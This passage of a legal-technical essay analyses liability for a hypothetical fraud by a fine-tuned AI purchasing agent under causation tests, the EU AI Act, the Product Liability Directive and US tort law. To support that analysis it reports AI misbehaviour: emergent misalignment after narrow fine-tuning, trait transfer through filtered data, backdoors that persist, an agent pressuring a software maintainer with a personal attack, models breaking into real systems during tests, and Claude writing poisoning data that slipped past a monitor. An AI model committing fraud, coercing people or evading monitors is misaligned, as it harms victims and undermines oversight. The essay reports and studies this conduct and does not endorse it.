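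Courts usually begin with a simpler test of causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The four rates imply that at most 12 of every 100 frauds by the complete agent would have happened without Birch's fine-tuning, so at least 88 depended on it. At least 60 likewise depended on Cedar's settings. Both figures exceed half, so if the court accepts that the test tasks fairly represent the incident, Birch and Cedar each probably caused the $6 million loss. The two figures add up to 148 because both include the 50 joint runs. Aster also meets the test, since there would have been no agent without its model. The test therefore covers nearly everyone involved but does not rank their responsibility.

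Ordinary people seem to have the same difficulty. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a developer learned before release that its AI could attack banking systems and released it anyway, while the user left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated cause, blame and foreseeability separately for the user, the AI and the developer, and judged whether the outcome would have been different without each one. Their ratings on this last question did not differ significantly between any two of the three.

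A negligence claim needs a different comparison from the one in the table. The victim complains that Birch fine-tuned the model carelessly, so Birch's agent should be compared with one that a careful company would have made from the same starting point for the same job. If careful fine-tuning would also have produced about 40 frauds per 1,000, Birch's carelessness made no difference to the harm. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that models learn broad misbehaviour more readily than the narrow kind in their training data, but that an extra penalty during training can keep the change narrow. An expert could retrain Birch's agent with that penalty and test it as a fifth version. Witnesses from the industry would need to address whether a reasonable maker of purchasing software would have known of the technique.

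The rates also measure only how often the agent cheated, not how much money the victim lost. If Cedar had capped each order at a few hundred dollars, the agent might still have cheated in 100 runs per 1,000, but the victim would have lost a small fraction of $6 million. A cap could therefore matter greatly to Cedar's fault without changing its share in the table.

### What fine-tuning adds

The misaligned answers that Dubiński and colleagues provoked belong to a pattern called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The original model never gave a misaligned answer to their selected questions, none of which concerned code. The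 fine-tuned model did so 20% of the time, and the later GPT-4.1, after the same fine-tuning, did so about 50% of the time. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class.

The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a company that fine-tuned a model and checked only for refusals would have seen nothing wrong. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the classroom version, which had first appeared harmless, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues worded their questions like its training prompts.

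How much fine-tuning adds depends heavily on the model it starts from. Domingues and colleagues applied the same 13 sets of harmful training data to eight open-weight models and tested each on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out items from the subject it had trained on. They scored each change as a fraction of the worst possible change:

change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

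Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 on average, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, Gemma-4-31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. The same training therefore severely damaged one model and barely affected another. Size did not explain the difference. The Qwen result may be partly an artefact, because the training method reached only some parts of that model's unusual design. The researchers also trained each combination only once.

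In the purchasing case, Aster's contribution may therefore be larger than the 2 frauds per 1,000 that its model commits alone. An expert could test this by fine-tuning several comparable open-weight models on Birch's training data. If their fraud rates barely changed, some of the 38 frauds per 1,000 that fine-tuning adds would reflect a weakness in Aster's model that Birch exposed.

Other work suggests that inherited and added behaviour can overlap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) locates a small set of internal patterns, present before any fine-tuning, that carry the broad misbehaviour. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Strengthening them in a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent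 Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Birch could use this evidence to argue that its training only activated a capacity for dishonesty that Aster had left in the model. Aster could reply that any capable model can represent dishonest behaviour, if only to recognise it, and that a dormant capacity is not a defect. Aster's argument is stronger if comparable models contain the same patterns, and weaker if other developers had found a practical way to suppress them.

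A general safety score is a poor substitute for a test of the specific harm, so if the harm is fraud, the expert should count instances of fraud. The field's usual measure is a set of eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues found that some training data left that score at zero while raising deception scores by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception.

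Deployment can also bring out harm by itself, as in the hypothetical rise from 2 to 12. Anthropic (2026) ran simulated deployments of leading models from six companies and found serious misbehaviour. Its researchers were looking for failures, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such misbehaviour happens. As a warning, they cite a real case in which an agent offered a change to a widely used piece of free software. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to press for a reversal.

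### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Birch may have written its training examples with another AI model, which is common practice because it is cheap. A fault in that model can pass to the new one unnoticed. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this effect subliminal learning. They made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write number sequences. They removed 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh GPT-4.1 on the rest. The new model gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as models trained on numbers from aligned models. Training on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered to remove wrong answers and any sign of misalignment, produced a rate of about 8%, against less than 1% for the controls.

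In these experiments, the trait passed only between models with the same or a closely matched starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point. The same condition is met when a modifier uses an earlier descendant of Aster's model to generate training data for a newer one.

Later work disagrees on how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular adapter-based method of fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues also saw it with full fine-tuning in one small model, although the trait faded in most of those runs as training continued. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, mentions a result in which traits passed between different base models. An expert witness should therefore not treat a difference in base model as proof that no traits passed from one model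 to the other.

So reading Birch's training data may reveal nothing even if the data caused the fault. Harmful data can also be disguised deliberately. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a monitor like those Anthropic uses in production, and after enough attempts Claude succeeded. If Birch screened its data, that is evidence of care, but only weak evidence that the fault came from somewhere else.

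### Faults that survive and safeguards that fade

Some harmful behaviour survives training meant to remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When told to format its answers as code, it still gave misaligned ones 0.41% of the time, while the original model never did. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports a similar partial recovery in models that process images. According to *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), hidden behaviours that an attacker plants before release typically lose 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of clean fine-tuning.

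The table is harder to interpret if a fault was weakened but not removed. Birch's model might have inherited a fault from Aster's, passed tests after Birch's training, and shown the fault again only under Cedar's instructions. In that case, a low rate of harmful behaviour for Birch's model in plain settings would not clear either Aster or Birch. The expert can check for this by running Aster's model under Cedar's exact instructions, which is one reason to insist on testing all four combinations.

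Fine-tuning can also remove the original developer's protections, even if the new data are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several studies in which ordinary instruction data weakened a model's safeguards, and notes that such data pass filters for toxic text. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that training on harmless data suppressed refusals, although the models could still detect harmful requests.

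Safety loss varies widely among public models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared models on Hugging Face with the instruction-following versions from the same families. In the family of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, safety scores were 4.9 points worse on average. However, the eight models in that average include Meta's own model from before its instruction training, which is an ancestor of the comparison model and so inherited nothing from it. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points, and individual results range from 14 points worse to 6 points better. A smaller Qwen family showed no average loss of safety. The researchers deliberately included some unsafe variants, so even the lower average may overstate the effect of typical fine-tuning.

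Because the results vary so much, no one can presume that fine-tuning weakened a given model, so the modifier has to measure the effect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends testing every fine-tuned version against a fixed set of safety prompts, and adds that there is not yet a reliable way to certify that a model stays safe after others modify it. Birch could have run the tests in the left-hand column of the table before selling anything, and the rise from 2 to 40 would have been easy to notice.

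### Where the test can fail

**The agent behaves differently under test.** The clearest reason for concern comes from Dubiński and colleagues, whose models looked safe until the prompt resembled their training data. An expert who tidies Cedar's instructions, or translates them into a neutral format, may remove the feature that triggered the fraud. Copying the original settings character for character avoids this.

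An agent may also act on the belief that its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model may therefore behave worse when told it is in a simulation than it would in real use, or better if it expects an inspection.

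Skilled auditors can find some hidden faults. When Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of the two harmless models. But the researchers had not trained the three models to hide their sabotage, so this result is weak evidence about models that have been trained to hide it.

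**The harm is rare.** TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first review of 141,006 security-test runs found break-ins in six, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a 1,000-run test would have about a 4% chance of producing a break-in. An expert who wanted a 95% chance of observing at least one would need roughly 70,000 runs.

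A result of zero therefore needs careful wording, because after 1,000 clean runs the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000. At that rate, an agent that places thousands of orders a day would soon fail. Small counts also make the baseline uncertain. If Aster's model commits 2 frauds in 1,000 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from well under 1 to about 7 per 1,000.

Searching records of real use can find rare events that a simulation would miss. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple search for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If Dogwood still has Cedar's logs, they would allow a much smaller search of the same kind across all 400 copies.

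If the settings of the copy that placed the orders are gone, the expert can fill in only the left-hand column. They could still work out from the 2 and the 40 that fine-tuning added 38 in plain settings, but nobody could tell how much of the remaining harm came from Cedar.

Retraining a lost model from its original data does not restore it. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, models that differed only in the random choices made during training adopted a planted persona in anywhere from 0% to 90% of their answers to the same prompt. A modifier that used a closed fine-tuning service may also not know how the service trained the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* points out that OpenAI, for instance, does not give details of its procedure.

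Many courts may assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have counted against it. This gives Aster, Birch and Dogwood a reason to keep their evidence, but it has little effect on Cedar, which has nothing left to lose.

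## Deciding when a modified model counts as a new product with a new maker

Expert evidence that Birch's fine-tuning made fraudulent orders more common would not settle whether Birch is the maker of a new product. The question matters because makers bear the heaviest duties under product rules. A substantial modification is a change large enough that the law treats the changed product as new and whoever changed it as its maker. The idea comes from physical goods. If a workshop rebuilds a factory press to run twice as fast, the original manufacturer's safety checks no longer apply to the machine, and only the workshop can repeat them.

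*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes the general test in the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. A modified product counts as new if the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, if the hazard has changed or the risk has grown, and if someone then supplies the product. Repairs and routine updates normally do not count. Some laws that affect AI agents use variants of this test to decide who must document and test an agent for regulators, and others use them to decide who must pay a victim, so a company can be the maker for one purpose and not for the other.

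### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is a professional user. The Act distinguishes models, such as Birch's weights, from the systems built on them, such as Birch's finished agent. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

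Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that someone else made if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its assessed purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider predicted and documented do not count. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose to draft the first assessment broadly so that fewer later changes count as substantial.

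Buying factory supplies is not a listed high-risk use, so Article 25 does not make Birch or Cedar the provider of a high-risk system. Birch is still the provider of an ordinary AI system because it built one on Aster's model, but few duties beyond transparency apply to such systems. Cedar is a deployer.

A small change of use could alter this even if the weights stay the same. If one of Cedar's customers told its copy to rank applicants for a warehouse job, the customer would have changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company becomes a provider as soon as its staff run a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if they check the result by hand. Schnurr thinks the answer is less clear when staff use a general assistant only to summarise or compare CVs, and warns that a low threshold would turn many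 ordinary users into providers. Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in that question, were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that includes his paper, although the views are his own.

Article 25 fits agents badly because an agent may take on a new purpose that nobody chose. Schnurr gives the example of a general assistant that gains tools and planning abilities, connects to a company's internal systems and starts contributing to high-risk decisions by itself. The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. According to the newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that markets a system for almost any use cannot avoid the high-risk classification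 by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Birch would therefore take a risk by advertising its purchasing agent as a helper for every office task.

The EU's amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the three triggers and the definition of substantial modification, but changed the first provider's duties to its successor. When another company becomes the provider of a system, the first provider no longer counts as one for that system, but it must still hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Regulators can now fine companies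 that breach them.

The amendments also delayed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The rules will cover most systems put on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to release early and then avoid such changes.

Another amended rule could affect Aster. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's provider about information and technical help. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a developer could make such agreements with thousands of strangers who download its weights.

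### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Aster's training took 3×10^24 operations, thirty times that threshold. The Act presumes systemic risk, which brings much heavier duties, only above 10^25 operations.

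The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The Commission's answer is that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For Birch the calculation is:

threshold = 3×10^24 ÷ 3 = 1×10^24 operations

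Birch's share = 2×10^23 ÷ 3×10^24 = 6.7%

Birch used one fifth of the threshold, so it is not the provider of a new general-purpose model. Cedar did no training, so it cannot reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider.

The guidelines set a fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot be expected to know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it. If the original poses no systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, which reverses the answer for Birch.

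| What Birch can find out | Threshold (operations) | Birch's 2×10^23 operations | Provider of a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster's figure, or a sound estimate of it | 1×10^24 | One fifth of the threshold | No |
| Neither | 3.3×10^22 | Six times the threshold | Yes |

The fallback treats a model whose training compute is unknown as if it were the smallest general-purpose model, so Birch's status would depend on what it knows as well as on what it did. Birch could probably avoid the fallback by estimating the compute Aster used, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the amount of training data. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. The estimate can be very rough, because Birch stays below the threshold as long as Aster used at least 6×10^23 operations, a fifth of the true figure. The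 fallback is a greater risk for a company that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service and cannot inspect the weights. In that case, the Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

The rule has some odd results. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the threshold applies only to downstream companies. If Aster had done Birch's fine-tuning itself, the result would have been a later stage of the same model, however much computing it took. The rule also doesn't add together modifications by different companies. If four companies in turn each added 30% of Aster's original computing, the last model would have had more training after leaving Aster than before, but no company would have crossed the threshold.

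Crossing the threshold has limited consequences. The modifier must document only its modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers or courts and expressly do not apply to liability law. The rise in fraud that the expert measured would not matter under the guidelines unless it amounted to a significant change in the model's capabilities or systemic risk.

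Aster may have fewer duties because it published its weights. The AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from drawing up technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, Aster must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and not charge for it. Even then, Aster must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

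Many open-weight models would not qualify for the exemption. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users. Restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable if they are proportionate and serve safety. The exemption may leave Birch with less information about how Aster trained the model, which would make the fallback threshold more likely to apply.

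### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 governs compensation for harm from defective products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg note that it expressly covers software, including AI systems and models, while the previous directive, from 1985, did not mention software. A software developer can therefore be liable as a manufacturer.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must adopt by the same date. If a state is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret national law in line with it as far as possible. A lawyer should therefore first check the statute of the country whose law governs the claim, then the release dates. If Aster released its model before the deadline and Birch released its agent afterwards, a claim against Aster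 would probably fall under the old rules and a claim against Birch under the new ones.

A company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the level of risk.

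Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should set the threshold for AI, so that any new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer under the directive. Companies would then face one test instead of two. But the Act's definition refers to a conformity assessment, which a purchasing agent never undergoes. The directive's general test suits Birch better. Birch probably counts as a manufacturer under it, because it turned a general model into a purchasing agent and sharply raised the fraud rate in the expert's test. It may count as one even without the rule on modification, since it sold its own finished agent, which contained Aster's model.

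Cedar probably does not count as a new maker, even though its settings raised the rate further. The agent still bought supplies, and Birch must have expected its customers to write instructions and set spending limits. The result might differ if Cedar had switched off a safeguard that Birch's risk assessment relied on.

If Aster's model is a component of Birch's product, Aster is liable for defects in the model itself but has a defence if the defect comes from the design of Birch's product. Birch has a defence if it became a manufacturer only by modifying the model and the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. It is harder to show that a part was unaffected in a neural network than in a mechanical product, because fine-tuning can change every weight. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but the agent's behaviour still depends on both the adapter and those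 weights.

It is also unclear whether Birch's changes were within Aster's control. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and an open licence permits everyone to modify the model. If that permission amounts to consent, the changes were within Aster's control, and Aster cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after release. However, the directive's preamble provides that a manufacturer does not consent to another company's software merely by making it technically possible to connect it. A court would have to decide whether an open licence is closer to consent or to making a connection technically possible.

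A manufacturer that can still update its software remains responsible for defects caused by an update, or by the lack of one needed for safety. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can update it for every user. Aster can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on Birch's computers. A substantial modification also restarts the period, normally ten years, after which claims expire.

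The directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a university group had given Aster's model away, a victim would have no claim against the group under the directive. The company that built the model into a commercial product would be liable for the product's defects, including any inherited from the model. Aster is less likely to qualify for the exemption if it charges for the model or collects users' personal data in return, because the directive treats both as signs of commercial supply. The exemption removes liability under the directive, whereas the AI Act's open-source exemption removes only some documentation duties.

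The directive doesn't help the victim recover the $6 million, because it covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of consumers' data, but not purely financial losses. It would apply if the same agent had ordered the wrong cleaning chemical for a household and the chemical had burned someone. The victim of the fraudulent orders must rely on national tort law, the general rules on wrongful harm. Hacker and Holweg expect courts applying those rules to look to the AI Act when deciding what a careful company should have done. They add that in some countries, including Germany, a breach of the Act may itself support a claim. Provider status could therefore still indirectly affect who pays.

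### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and many courts follow the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. Under the second Restatement of Torts, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". This condition is the basis of the substantial-change defence, which protects the manufacturer when someone else's later alteration caused the injury.

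In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker caught his hand through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for the altered machine, even though the company knew how its customer used the machine. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim over a forklift whose overhead guard was easy to remove, because the manufacturer might have intended people to use it without the guard.

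Aster would cite *Robinson*, since Birch retrained the model without Aster's help. The victim would cite *Lopez*, since Aster published its weights so that others could retrain them, and retraining can weaken safeguards. Courts elsewhere put more weight on foreseeability. Hacker and Holweg quote an Ohio decision, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan* (1995), under which failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect. A manufacturer that is not liable for a design defect may still have a duty to warn.

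American law also has special rules for suppliers of components. Under the third Restatement, a supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building the component into the product and this integration made the product defective. A developer that only publishes its weights takes no part in a stranger's design, but one whose engineers help a customer choose training data and test the agent may well have taken a substantial part in the integration.

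*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, shows that courts may apply these rules to AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the plaintiff pursue a claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer for its part in a chatbot app. The judge was ruling at an early stage on the plaintiff's allegations, and the parties later agreed to settle, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

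These rules already cover Birch, because it sold the agent as its own product. Birch could blame Cedar's settings under the substantial-change defence, but writing instructions for a purchasing agent looks like ordinary use. As in Europe, product liability doesn't cover the victim's kind of loss, so the victim would have to sue for negligence or fraud. Against such a claim, Aster could still argue that Birch's changes, not its own model, caused the loss.

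### Hacker and Holweg's proposal

Hacker and Holweg's main criticism of the Commission's April 2025 draft is that the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, and many changes use no training at all, such as new instructions, a filter, or a collection of documents for the model to consult. The criticism also applies to the final guidelines, which kept the one-third threshold.

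They consider treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless tests show that its risks have not materially changed. This fits the Act's focus on risk, but they think it would overburden small companies. They prefer to keep the one-third threshold and add consequence scanning, a structured review of who might be harmed and how. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found major new risks.

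A few of their examples show how the test would work. An assistant that searches ordinary company files would not make its owner a provider, but one that searches a nuclear regulator's files might. Fine-tuning on hate speech would count however little computing it took, and so would retraining a model to remove its refusals. Instructions would not normally count unless they introduced a major risk, for example by telling the model to deceive people. Distillation would create an entirely new model, and its maker would have all the duties of a provider.

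Cedar's instructions would probably not count under this test. The result for Birch depends on how thorough the review is. Hacker and Holweg regard well-curated industrial data as generally low-risk, and old purchase orders seem to fit that description. A review on paper could therefore clear Birch, while comparing the model's behavior before and after fine-tuning would show the rise in fraud. They recommend such comparisons as good practice, but their test for provider status does not always require them. The proposal would be stronger if it required them for agents that can spend money.

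They also propose a voluntary store of original models, so investigators could check whether a fault was already in the original model. If a developer had not deposited its model, a new law could presume the fault was the developer's until the developer proved otherwise. This would matter most for closed models, since investigators can already download an open-weight model unless its developer has withdrawn it.

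### Choosing a yardstick

Each of these tests relies on one or more of four measures, and the measures give different answers for the same two companies.

| Yardstick | Birch | Cedar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | 6.7% of the original, so no new maker | None, so no new maker | Misses small changes with large effects |
| Change in behaviour | Frauds rise from 2 to 40 per 1,000, so a new maker | Frauds rise from 40 to 100, so perhaps a new maker | Needs tests and an agreed cut-off |
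| Change in purpose | A general model becomes a purchasing agent, so a new maker | The agent still buys supplies, so no new maker | Misses an agent that does the same job dishonestly |
| Change in control | Birch held and retrained the weights, so a new maker | Cedar controlled the settings but did not alter the model | Can free a developer that gives up control |

**Computing** is the easiest to check, because companies can usually work it out from their records and the answer does not depend on an expert's choice of test. But it has little connection with harm. The insecure-code experiments described earlier produced broad misbehaviour with 6,000 training examples. At 500 tokens each, one pass through them is 3 million tokens, about a millionth of the trillions on which developers train large models. More companies may cross the threshold as fine-tuning grows. Hacker and Holweg cite an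 estimate that training after the main run accounted for about 40% of the computing for OpenAI's o1, although OpenAI did that training itself.

A change in **behaviour** is the criterion closest to what the victim cares about. The cut-off is hard to set, since a regulator could defend a line at a doubling of the harm or at a tenfold rise. The criterion also covers too many companies, because almost every deployer's instructions change how an agent behaves. Schnurr describes a hospital where one company updates a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second company's alarm system, which relies on those scores, then performs worse. The second system's behaviour has changed although nobody modified it, and it would make little sense to call its owner a new manufacturer.

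A test based on change of purpose can use contracts and advertising as evidence, and it covers redeployment that leaves the weights unchanged. It works well for a product with one declared use. It is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no narrow original purpose to compare with. It also misses a modification that makes a purchasing agent commit fraud, because the agent's purpose is still purchasing.

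The **control** criterion assigns responsibility to the company that could test and correct the change. Aster could not test an agent it had never seen, while Birch could have run the comparison before its first sale. But if control were the only criterion, developers could reduce their responsibility by giving it up. A developer that publishes weights with weak safeguards would bear less responsibility than one that keeps its model on its own servers and fixes faults as they appear.

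A court deciding compensation should start with control, asking whether the company could have tested the altered agent before supplying it. It should then look at behaviour, asking whether the alteration materially raised the risk of the kind of harm that occurred. Birch meets both conditions. Heavy use of computing could create a presumption that the modifier made a new product, but courts should never treat light use as proof that it did not. Purpose matters most for regulators, who must decide which rules apply before any harm occurs.

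Aster may still be accountable even if Birch counts as a new maker. Under the AI Act, the new provider of a high-risk system replaces the old one, which makes sense when a regulator needs one company to complete the paperwork. But under the Product Liability Directive and the American component rules, the supplier of a defective model can remain liable alongside the company that built a product from it.

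## Dividing the loss among developer, modifier, deployer and user

When several companies are liable for the same fraud, a court must decide how much each owes and who bears the shortfall if one cannot pay. Under the rules that American officials and scholars now propose, the victim in the purchasing case would recover between $1 million and the full $6 million, depending on the rule.

### The same loss under different rules

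Suppose a jury assigns 10% of the fault to Aster, 40% to Birch and 50% to Cedar. Aster published its model without checking how it behaved after ordinary fine-tuning. Birch sold its agent without comparing it with the model it started from. Cedar put no limit on the size of an order. The jury assigns no fault to the customer, who only asked the copy to buy supplies. Suppose also that Cedar has not yet sold its business to Dogwood and can pay the $1 million that the business is worth.

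By fault, Aster owes $0.6 million, Birch $2.4 million and Cedar $3 million. What they actually pay depends on the rule (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Rule | Aster | Birch | Cedar | Victim receives | Victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer pays | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Each pays only its own share | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Joint and several liability | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
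| Strict liability of the original developer, which then recovers the others' shares | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Strict liability of the original developer, with no recovery | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

If only the deployer, Cedar, pays, the victim bears the $5 million shortfall. Cedar would pay the same $1 million whether the fraud cost $2 million or $60 million, so deployers benefit from owning little. If each company pays only its own share, the victim bears the $2 million that Cedar owes but does not have. Birch pays $2.4 million however poor its customer is, so it has no reason to check whether Cedar could pay for an accident.

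Under joint and several liability, the solvent companies bear the unpaid $2 million. The table divides it between Aster and Birch in proportion to their fault, which adds $0.4 million to Aster's bill and $1.6 million to Birch's. This rewards suppliers who choose their customers carefully, but it also makes Aster pay for a default it could not have prevented. Not every court reallocates an unpaid share this way. Without reallocation, if the victim collected everything from Aster, Aster would recover $2.4 million from Birch and $1 million from Cedar and lose $2.6 million, as much as under strict liability with recovery.

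If Aster is strictly liable and cannot recover anything, it bears the whole loss, and the rule rewards careless modifiers and deployers, who pay nothing.

These rules also differ in whether they would have prevented the fraud. Suppose the $6 million loss had a 1% chance of happening, and a $30,000 spending check would have removed that risk. The check is worth buying, because the expected loss is $60,000. If only the deployer pays, Cedar's expected bill is $10,000, so it skips the check. If each company pays only its own share, the expected bills are $6,000 for Aster, $24,000 for Birch and $10,000 for Cedar, and no company gains by buying the check alone. Joint and several liability raises Birch's expected bill to $40,000, which makes the check worthwhile for Birch. Strict liability without recovery gives Aster the strongest incentive, at $60,000, but a large bill prevents harm only if the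 company that receives it can reduce the risk, and Aster doesn't run the agent and may never have heard of Cedar.

Dividing the loss by causation instead of fault would change the amounts again. The expert averaged the test results over the possible orders of the changes and attributed 2 of every 100 frauds to Aster, 63 to Birch and 35 to Cedar. If each company were liable only for that share, the victim would receive $4.9 million, because Birch, which can pay, would owe more of the debt.

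### Making the deployer or the instructing user pay

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued plainly for this rule at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), he resists describing agents as actors that "break loose" with wills of their own. On this view, when a tool carries out an order, the law should focus on the person who gave the order, not the tool. He added that some companies had described their systems as out of human control, but logs later showed those systems following human instructions. These were conference remarks, not an FTC rule.

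American agency law already tends to place responsibility on the deployer. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in ways neither its designer nor its user expected. Scholars who prefer to treat the AI as something like an employee also hold the deployer liable. An employer pays for its employees' wrongs because it directs their work and profits from it, and Cedar did both with its 400 copies. Holding the deployer liable also helps the victim, since the deployer is usually the easiest company to identify.

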